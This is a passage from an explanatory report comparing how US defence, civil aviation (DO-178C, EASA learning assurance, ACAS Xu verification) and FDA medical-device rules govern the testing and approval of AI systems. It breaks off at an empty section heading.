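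The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) describes how a team writes the strategy. The program manager forms a group to draft it early enough to influence the contract. For AI systems, this group must include experts in AI and its data. The finished strategy records the scope of testing that the program manager and the testers agreed on, and the reasons for it. The group updates it at later decisions or after major changes.

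Each strategy includes an integrated decision support key, which links every important decision to the criteria the system must meet and the data needed to check them. A simple key for the drone might look like this:

| Decision | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Award the contract | The model misses fewer than 1 truck in 100 | Results on the independent test set |
| Build the first 20 drones | The recogniser works equally well on the drone's small computer | Developmental flights and replayed pictures |
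| Issue drones to units | Soldiers report trucks correctly within one minute | Operational test with a reconnaissance unit |
| Install a retrained model | It does better in snow and no worse elsewhere | Regression tests and new winter flights |

A key like this lets decision-makers agree on what they need to see before a supplier presents whatever results it has. JSP 936 leaves that problem to the risk owner. The team still has to choose sensible criteria, and a bad choice would not be obvious from the table.

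In developmental testing, engineers check whether the drone meets its technical requirements. The department issued guidebooks for this work in February and September 2025, including one on AI-enabled systems. The guidebooks are advisory, so a program manager can ignore recommendations such as measuring worst-case performance separately from the average.

In operational testing, soldiers would use the drone on realistic missions while an independent military test agency collected the data. The agency assesses effectiveness, which is whether the unit accomplishes its mission, and suitability, which includes reliability, safety and ease of maintenance. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate the AI as part of the whole system, but testing the model by itself is optional. Testers must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.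 Survivability tests must include attacks on the AI, such as poisoning its training data or trying to deceive it.

The manual sets out in detail what AI evidence belongs in the plan, but gives no matching layout for the results. Its only sentence on the testers' report refers them to the department's general reporting rules. A careful tester could report the miss rate beside every criterion in the decision key, but another could describe the drone's overall performance and leave the reader to search for how well the recogniser worked in fog.

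The report goes to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage. This role is roughly similar to the UK risk owner's. For systems on a special oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent head of testing, reviews exceptions to the manuals. A small drone might not be on that list, in which case the army would supervise most of its own testing.

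The US documents differ in how far they bind a team and how much of a template they provide:

| Document | Status | AI content | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding for weapons | Extra review above a certain level of autonomy | None for test results |
| Manual 5000.100 | Binding | Refers to Manual 5000.101 where AI is involved | Lists of sections for six purchasing routes |
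| Manual 5000.101 | Binding for operational and live-fire tests | Data, metrics, model cards and monitoring | List of contents, but no blank cards |
| Guidebooks for developmental testing (2025) | Advice | Test methods | No compulsory form |
| Chief Digital and AI Office test framework (2024) | Supplementary guidance | Planning of AI tests | Optional framework for a strategy |

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's AI work. Its framework and accompanying test guidance are supplementary, so they help teams that already know about them and want to follow them.

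Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied the effects of this scattered guidance in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They followed two hypothetical programs, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each step, they rated the department's support for needs such as data quality and monitoring as explicit, partial or absent.

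Lugo and Davis found explicit support for AI testing only when they included the supplementary guidance. Instructions were weak or absent on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and handling a gradual loss of performance. They conclude that program offices have to rely on inconsistent local interpretation, and recommend a version of the pathway designed for AI.

Their invented program cannot show how often real teams miss something. Their list of the principal documents, compiled in November 2025, also omits Manuals 5000.100 and 5000.101. Manual 5000.101, the AI test manual, applies to software purchases too and covers several of the subjects on which they found little help, including data records and monitoring, so some of the gaps may be smaller than they appear. But if two researchers who searched the official collections left it off their list, a busy program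 office could overlook it as well.

Both manuals took effect on 9 December 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department planned to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether this will change the two manuals, so a team starting work now should check for newer versions.

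### Ten AI projects under audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the department's approach to Responsible AI, its name for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. The ten included all the main armed services, several agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their projects included AI agents and automatic target recognition, which is the same kind of task as finding trucks.

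EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main answers:

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the department's Responsible AI tenets | Four respondents said that none did |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified them; four had not |
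| Oversight bodies in official guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in official guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The answer on risks may matter most for testing, because under Manual 5000.101 a risk assessment helps determine how much testing a system needs. An office that hasn't identified the risks has little basis for choosing between a dozen test flights and several hundred. The manual also requires a monitoring plan, but three respondents didn't know whether continuous monitoring would happen.

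These answers do not prove that anyone broke the rules. GAO asked about Responsible AI, not compliance with the test manuals, and some projects may have been too early in development or outside the manual's scope. GAO also ran the survey from June to August 2025, only about half a year after the manual took effect. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. GAO warns against generalising from the survey.

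Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in the survey, the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. The Air Force said contractors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Manual 5000.101 requires the program manager to give testers access to training data and model specifications, but, as in the UK, that access depends on the contract.

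Lessons from earlier contracts could help with this, but in a separate review GAO found that officials at the Department of Defense and three other agencies weren't prepared to share what they had learned about buying AI, because their policies didn't require them to collect it. The missing lessons include useful contract terms on data rights and testing. A new drone team may therefore repeat an earlier team's mistakes in negotiating those terms.

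There are few central staff who could help. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished. The department leaves most of the practical work, such as testing the 378 systems, to its component organisations, but the vacancies mean fewer people are available to write common guidance and advise inexperienced teams.

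A council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a set of tools for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that period that collaboration could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

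GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email, but GAO lists no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. One of these, from a GAO report on the AI workforce, was to set a timetable for defining and identifying the people who do AI work. The department partly agreed and said it needed more money.

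### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and is independent of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions the law didn't require and reduce its civilian staff.

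According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office fell from 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30. These figures come from GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The posts listed by area in the audit's appendix add up to 89 before the cuts, rather than 126, and 30 afterwards, rising to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group went from 19 posts to four, then to five.

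The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs came off the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed its attention. The remaining staff still had more work than they could handle. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure offices made classified programs harder to oversee.

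The officers said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They know the work well, but they had an interest in defending their office. GAO's published summary doesn't name a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. The risk is still plausible, especially for AI. A reviewer without statistical training might see 3,000 successful pictures in a drone report and not ask how many different trucks they show.

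Faster purchasing routes add to the problem. One of them, the middle tier of acquisition, lets the services develop and field equipment without some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs were on the oversight list. Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Their concern is about what the rules permit, and is not evidence that any service has avoided tests this way.

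*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them, arguing that Congress had always intended the unclassified reports to be public (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). POGO, a watchdog group, has archived copies, but these don't cover future reports. Public test reports would help suppliers and researchers learn what evidence the department had accepted or rejected for earlier systems.

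### The case for speed, and the objections

Hegseth justified the cuts in his memorandum by arguing that redundant functions affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

According to GAO, the department's January 2026 AI strategy puts it on a wartime footing, calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timetables for development. The strategy directs officials to measure how new AI affects military missions. It also defines Responsible AI partly as the use of models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. In September, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that has not kept pace with technology.

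While soldiers wait two years for the drone, they may have to search for trucks on foot, and the recogniser may be out of date when it arrives. A commander could reasonably accept a drone that misses 5% of trucks if the alternative misses 20%. But the commander needs test results to know whether those figures are right, and a mission measure can be misleading if the first units to try the drone work only in good weather.

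The dispute depends largely on why testing takes so long. GAO reported in December 2025 that programs had blamed some delays on problems found during tests. If the drone's first trial with camouflaged trucks is just before fielding, a failure could delay the program by months. Cancelling the trial would protect the schedule, but soldiers would then discover any problem in use. An earlier trial could find the same problem with less delay.

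GAO therefore recommended that the department involve testers earlier, test in repeated small steps, collect users' opinions throughout development and make more use of digital twins (detailed computer models of a system). It found these practices largely missing from the policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. The department and its services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was that the Navy require agreements on regular feedback from users.

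All 13 remained open in March 2026, with planned completion dates from the end of 2026 to January 2028. The test office had lost most of its posts within about a month of Hegseth's order, so the department reduced the independent checks long before it planned to finish the reforms that might make testing faster.

Warren and Norcross also objected that the department had published no analysis to support the cuts. They cited a provision in the 2026 defence act that requires the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The office has since begun to analyse its own workforce and workload. GAO raised further questions, including whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programs, whether its director has enough control over staffing, and whether the government should keep test data in its own repository instead of relying on a contractor's.

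## Civil aviation: set objectives and records for machine learning

Companies that write ordinary airliner software know in advance which records a regulator will expect, because they follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software meets their airworthiness rules. DO-178C covers the results as well as the plan. Neither the British nor the American defence rules for AI cover both in comparable detail.

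### How DO-178C works

Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. This effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
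| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the developer does the check. The last column shows how the work grows. For example, a monitor might take control of a drone if the drone is below 100 metres or outside its permitted area. Level B needs only two tests of this decision, one where the monitor acts and one where it doesn't. Level A needs a third because the tests must show that height alone and position alone can each trigger the monitor.

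Each objective in DO-178C has a named record. The applicant starts with a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, records test outcomes in the Software Verification Results, and finishes with a Software Accomplishment Summary that lists any departures from the plan. DO-178C specifies what each record must contain but leaves the layout to the applicant.

None of this measures a failure rate. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could demonstrate, so they rely on evidence of how carefully the developers worked. DO-178C leaves the argument connecting its objectives to safety implicit, so C. Michael Holloway of NASA had to reconstruct it in *Explicate '78* (2015). The standard's good record in service gives some reassurance, but it comes from software written by hand.

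### Where the scheme breaks down

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera picture and send its position to the autopilot. The company would run into trouble at each stage of DO-178C:

1. The team must refine "find the runway" until a programmer could write the code without further information. Nobody can describe every runway in such detail, so training pictures replace the detailed requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for choosing or labelling pictures.
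2. Reviewers must trace the code to the requirements, which they can do for the program that runs the network but not for its parameters.
3. Testers must exercise the code thoroughly. A network runs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one picture may execute every statement. The coverage record would be complete and nearly worthless.
4. Testers choose a few inputs from each group and assume that similar inputs produce similar results, which isn't a safe assumption with a trained network.

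EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific regulators a similar explanation in a September conference paper.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of objectives for the data and the training as well as the finished model. The version described here is from the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance, but EASA can refer to it when reviewing a particular project. The UK's Military Aviation Authority also points applicants to EASA's work.

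The main steps for the runway network would be:

| Step | What the applicant does | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explains how it will meet each objective | Plan for learning assurance |
| Requirements | Defines the ODD, including camera contrast and blur, and the quality of data it needs | Requirements that experts have reviewed |
| Data management | Collects, labels and cleans pictures, then divides them into three sets | Data traceable to their source, with checks for gaps and bias |
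| Training | Chooses the model and sets acceptable results in advance | Training curves and results on the validation data |
| Model verification | Measures performance on independent data, then tries noise, fog and unfamiliar pictures | Results for the trained model, covering all pairs of ODD conditions |
| Implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | List of every conversion and its effect |
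| Verification on the target hardware | Repeats the tests on that computer, then connects the real sensors | Second set of results, with any differences explained |

The data step depends heavily on judgement. One method divides the ODD into boxes and counts the pictures in each. With five levels of visibility, six times of day, ten distances and four runway surfaces, there are 1,200 boxes. The count shows which boxes are empty, but not whether 500 pictures in one box are all of the same airport. EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work.

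For safety-related systems, EASA says the independent data should have no data point in common with the other two sets. Like the Pentagon's manual, this wouldn't by itself stop a team from putting neighbouring video frames in different sets. EASA is stricter about reusing the independent data. If the network fails and the team retrains it, that data may no longer be valid, and the team may have to collect more.

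Applicants must also provide a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. One formula in the concept paper is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training pictures, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit. If d is 1 million, n is 10 million and δ is 5%, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion pictures.

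EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and it allows applicants to derive a bound from independent test data instead. This bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By a standard statistical inequality, about 15,000 independent pictures drawn from the expected mix of conditions are enough for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence.

The last step checks whether answers change because the aircraft's computer stores the parameters less precisely. The applicant must set tolerances for these changes and explain any difference between the two sets of results. EASA also warns that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover some features of graphics processors, the chips that developers commonly use to train and run networks.

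EASA sets no accuracy figure for any of these steps. The applicant proposes acceptable levels for its own use, and EASA reviews them. Civil aviation therefore has a much more definite list of evidence than JSP 936, but the applicant and EASA still negotiate how much is enough.

### What the rules cover in December 2026

The concept paper is not binding, and the binding rules are unfinished. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

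The first proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled examples). It defers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), generative AI, and hybrids of learned and rule-based systems.

EASA (2026) has begun work on some of these in a draft third issue of the concept paper, released in June. The draft adds reinforcement learning, rule-based (symbolic) AI and Level 3 systems, where a human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft is exploratory, so an applicant with such a system can see what EASA is considering but can't rely on a settled list of objectives.

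Industry is writing its own standard alongside the rules, through a joint committee that EUROCAE and its American partner, SAE International, formed in 2019. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324, and SAE International calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. A presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

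ED-324 concentrates on models that developers train before use and then freeze. The committee plans a separate study of what reinforcement learning would require, and worked use cases, by June 2027. A company certifying a runway network now must therefore agree its approach with EASA project by project, with the concept paper as the best available guide.

EASA said in 2024 that it would not yet accept systems that keep learning in flight. It told Halldale, the trade publisher of *Navigating the Runway*, that the new proposal keeps this restriction for safety-related systems. Developers can still improve a model, but they must retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change.

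### ACAS Xu and the limits of proof

Researchers have tested formal proof most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning advice to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. One version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. They were a prototype, but the system that the industry later standardised uses tables.

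Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives a score to each of five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft will reach the same height.

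In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues built a solver to prove properties of these networks. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is:

- 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
- within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- on a heading within about 2.4 degrees of head-on, to one side
- flying at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone flies at 980 or more.

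The Reluplex solver looks for a counterexample. Each network has 300 neurons that either pass on a positive value or output zero. If the solver fixes which neurons are at zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations that it can check exactly. Checking every combination would mean 2^300 cases, so Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. The search took about eight hours of computing in total and found no counterexample in the 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked for this property. They left out three networks for situations where the aircraft won't reach the same height for a minute or more, because "clear of conflict" can then be the right advice.

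This proof covers only about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range by volume. It excludes the mirror-image case, where the other aircraft's heading is just to the other side of head-on. At these speeds the aircraft would close the gap in less than a second, so a turn would come too late if they were already at the same height. The proof shows that the networks give consistent advice in this situation, but it provides little evidence about whether the advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues proved several other properties and found a counterexample to another, in which a network advised a turn that it should not have.

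Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every instruction and another aircraft that only flew straight. They still found encounters that ended in a collision, which a regulator who had seen only the earlier proofs might well not have expected.

Another gap is that many tools prove properties for exact numbers, while real computers round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find wrong answers in image networks that a verifier had declared robust. This is a good reason for EASA to require separate checks on the aircraft's own hardware.

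Verification is now much faster than it was in 2017. In an annual competition for verification tools, the leading tools answer nearly all of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. In 2022 the competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, some 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The tools proved some properties of it, but only for small changes to particular pictures. EASA described formal methods in 2024 as promising but limited to "local evaluations". For the runway network, a tool might prove that slight noise in one picture won't shift the estimated position of the runway by more than a metre, but that proof would not cover pictures of another airport.

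### A simpler component that limits the network

Architectural mitigation, which UK military aviation also relies on, can make up for gaps in a proof. Mathieu Damour and colleagues used it for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Their system used the networks only in regions where they could prove that the advice agreed with the original table. Elsewhere, a simple check switched to a stored part of the table. This design needed less memory than storing the whole table and removed the need to argue that the networks were safe where the proof had failed.

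A camera network has no such table to fall back on, but a monitor can compare it with another instrument. Suppose the runway network gives a dangerously wrong position on 1 landing in 10,000, and a monitor that uses satellite navigation catches 999 of every 1,000 such errors. Only 1 landing in 10 million would then involve an error that gets through. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate for the network alone would take about 30 million landings without a failure. With the monitor, the team needs about 30,000 landings for the network and 3,000 trials in which the monitor catches a wrong position. (Both results are at 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.)

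The saving depends on the monitor catching the errors that the network actually makes. If the team tests the monitor with random wrong positions, but the network's typical mistake is to choose the parallel runway 200 metres away, the figure of 999 in 1,000 may be far too high. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network also can't help much in fog. The monitor must not raise too many false alarms either, since each one makes the crew abandon a landing that was probably safe.

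Aviation practice already gives credit for this kind of design. Under ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, two independent parts may share protection against a hazardous failure. One part, such as the monitor, stays at Level B, and the other can drop as low as Level D if its own failure would have only minor effects. For ordinary software, moving from Level B to Level D reduces the second part's objectives from 69 to 26. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to build monitors that keep complex functions within safe limits.

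EASA's framework also includes safety risk mitigation and requires the system to monitor its operational design domain (ODD) and detect unfamiliar inputs. A network that advises pilots on which airport to divert to would be harder to monitor, because no simple rule defines a bad choice.

### Too much evidence, or too little

The learning-assurance part of EASA's concept paper contains 48 objectives, not counting extra ones for reused models. These add to DO-178C, which still applies to the software that runs the network, and to separate objectives for human factors, security and ethics. EASA adjusts the requirements to the risk, so they are lighter for minor applications. But the agency has noticed that some applicants are moving back towards rule-based AI because of aviation's high safety standards. That may be a good result where rules are adequate, but nobody has written adequate rules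 for recognising a runway in a picture.

Pilots' representatives worry more that the rules will be too lenient. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs and processing nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and humans to keep sole authority over decisions. Excluding black boxes would, if applied strictly, rule out most large neural networks, however well they performed in tests. EASA instead accepts a combination of measured performance, controlled training and enough explanation for the people who use the system. The association has an interest in keeping pilots in charge, but a crew has little time during a landing to work out why the runway marker has moved.

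Companies that expect to use the rules were more concerned with what to attempt first. The regulatory team at CAE, which makes flight simulators, expects authorities to demand proof of good training data and a full risk assessment before they authorise any use. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advises schools to focus on Level 1 systems for now. He says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

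Under EASA's proposal, some AI tools that engineers use on the ground may need no approval if people fully and independently check their output. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft test cases for the runway network without certifying the model, as long as someone checks every case. With thousands of cases, checking them could take longer than writing them by hand.

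## Medical devices: a fixed submission form and changes approved in advance

DO-178C lists the records that aircraft software suppliers must produce but lets them choose the layout. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fixes the layout too. Most companies seeking to sell a new device in the United States must enter their evidence in an interactive PDF called the electronic Submission Template and Resource (eSTAR). FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorisations in October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), though some are new versions of the same product.

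There are three main routes to market. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with no suitable predicate, so the company must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require prospective tests on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

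### How eSTAR works

A company that has trained a model to mark suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays would download the form and answer questions about the device. Each answer determines which questions appear next. The form has sections for the intended use, device description, labelling, software documentation, performance tests and technical standards. Most of the detailed evidence is attached, such as a study report or a video of the software in use. FDA's *eSTAR Program*, a page of instructions for applicants, describes the layout as a complement to the templates that FDA reviewers use internally. A reviewer should therefore find the performance study in the same place in every submission.

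According to RegDesk's *Understanding the FDA e-STAR Program*, the form became compulsory for 510(k) submissions on 1 October 2023 and for De Novo requests two years later, with some exemptions. It is still optional for premarket approval, so makers of the riskiest devices can choose another layout.

If the X-ray company leaves a required field empty, the form still displays "eSTAR INCOMPLETE" and FDA's online portal won't accept it. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, FDA then screens complete forms for technical faults, within 15 days for De Novo requests. The screeners look for irrelevant attachments and for wrong answers, which may hide later questions that the company should have answered. FDA can put a faulty submission on hold, and treats it as withdrawn if no replacement arrives within 180 days.

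These checks catch missing documents but don't assess the quality of the evidence. A report on 40 patients at one hospital fills the performance field as well as a report on 4,000 patients at ten. FDA's reviewers assess quality later and can ask for more evidence. According to Oakes (2021), in *FDA expands eSTAR filing to de novo devices, IVDs*, FDA said it had extended the form to De Novo requests "without changing our statutory or data requirements".

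### What FDA recommends for AI

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January of that year, covers what an AI company should put in the form. For most subjects, FDA explains why it needs the information, what to include and where to put it. For the X-ray software, the main items would be:

| Subject | What the company would supply | Place in the submission |
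|---|---|---|
| Device description | Intended users, compatible X-ray machines, and how much of the work the software automates | Device description |
| Labelling | Accuracy, results for important subgroups, and known limits | Labelling |
| Risks | Hazards and safeguards, including the risk that users misunderstand the output | Risk management file |
| Development data | Hospitals, dates, patients, labels and gaps | Software description |
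| Model | Enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent | Software description |
| Test data | Hospitals, patients, and how experts established the right answers | Performance testing |

The Pentagon and EASA ban using the same examples for training and testing. In its draft, FDA goes further and says test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, because a model can learn something irrelevant about a site. For example, if all the melanoma photographs in a collection include a ruler, the model may learn to recognise rulers. In one of its few numerical recommendations, FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

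The company also needs evidence for the answers it treats as correct, because doctors often disagree about an image. It should report how many doctors labelled the X-rays, their qualifications, whether they could see each other's answers, and how much those answers differed.

FDA asks for confidence intervals with every performance estimate, and for results by age, sex, race, disease severity, site and equipment. Suppose 60 of the patients in the X-ray study have a collapsed lung and the software finds 54, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. If 12 of the 60 are over 75 and the software finds nine of them, the rate for this group is 75%, but the interval runs from 47% to 91%. A company could therefore fill in the whole subgroup table and the reviewer still couldn't tell whether the software misses half of these older patients or only one in ten.

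Human factors need separate evidence. A model may perform well, but a tired radiologist may still take an unmarked X-ray to mean the patient is healthy. FDA therefore wants companies to show that the intended users can understand the output and act on it correctly. It also wants to know about any difference between the tested version and the one they will sell, partly so that nobody adjusts the model after seeing the test results.

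MedTech Dive reports that FDA recommended a plan to monitor for drift after sale, such as drift caused by changes in patients or disease patterns. If the hospital has to do some of the monitoring, the labelling should explain how. The draft also covers the public summary of the submission and includes an example with a completed model card, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, though the card is optional.

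FDA had neither finalised nor replaced this draft by early October 2026, and its page for the draft is marked "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA priority list had the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version won't be binding. The X-ray company has to use the form, but it can propose other ways to show that its AI works.

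### The predetermined change control plan

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which discourages companies from improving their models. With a predetermined change control plan, the company can get approval for specific changes before it makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which FDA's August 2025 version, the current one, keeps:

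- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company plans to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It also links each planned change to the relevant tests.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks.

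FDA reviews the plan as part of the original submission. The company can then make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update of this kind. Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 when some of this information is missing.

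The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets, which were to find more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and to clear more than 80% of those without it (specificity). Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
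|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. But both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. Version 2 gave three more correct answers in each group.

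A 10-point margin is also generous. A version that found slightly fewer patients than its predecessor could pass, and if a company compared each update only with the one before, several small losses could add up. IMVARIA guards against this by comparing with the originally authorised version. It used the same 300 patients whose data had supported the original authorisation, which makes the comparison fair but provides no evidence from new hospitals. EASA's warning about reusing independent data also applies here.

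Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, also mention a Fibresolve model that predicts deaths from a range of lung diseases. A plan for improving the diagnosis would not cover selling that prediction, which would give the device a new intended use. An authorised plan is not blanket permission for new uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026). IMVARIA would need a new submission with evidence about the predictions. Extending the diagnosis to children would probably need one too, since the study included only adults. In its summary of FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, the FDA Group, a consultancy, lists new patient populations among the changes generally unsuitable for a plan.

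Few companies have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024 reported one. One limit is that companies have to anticipate their changes when they submit a device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), which discusses an EU proposal to adopt similar plans, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't do this.

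### What the public summaries leave out

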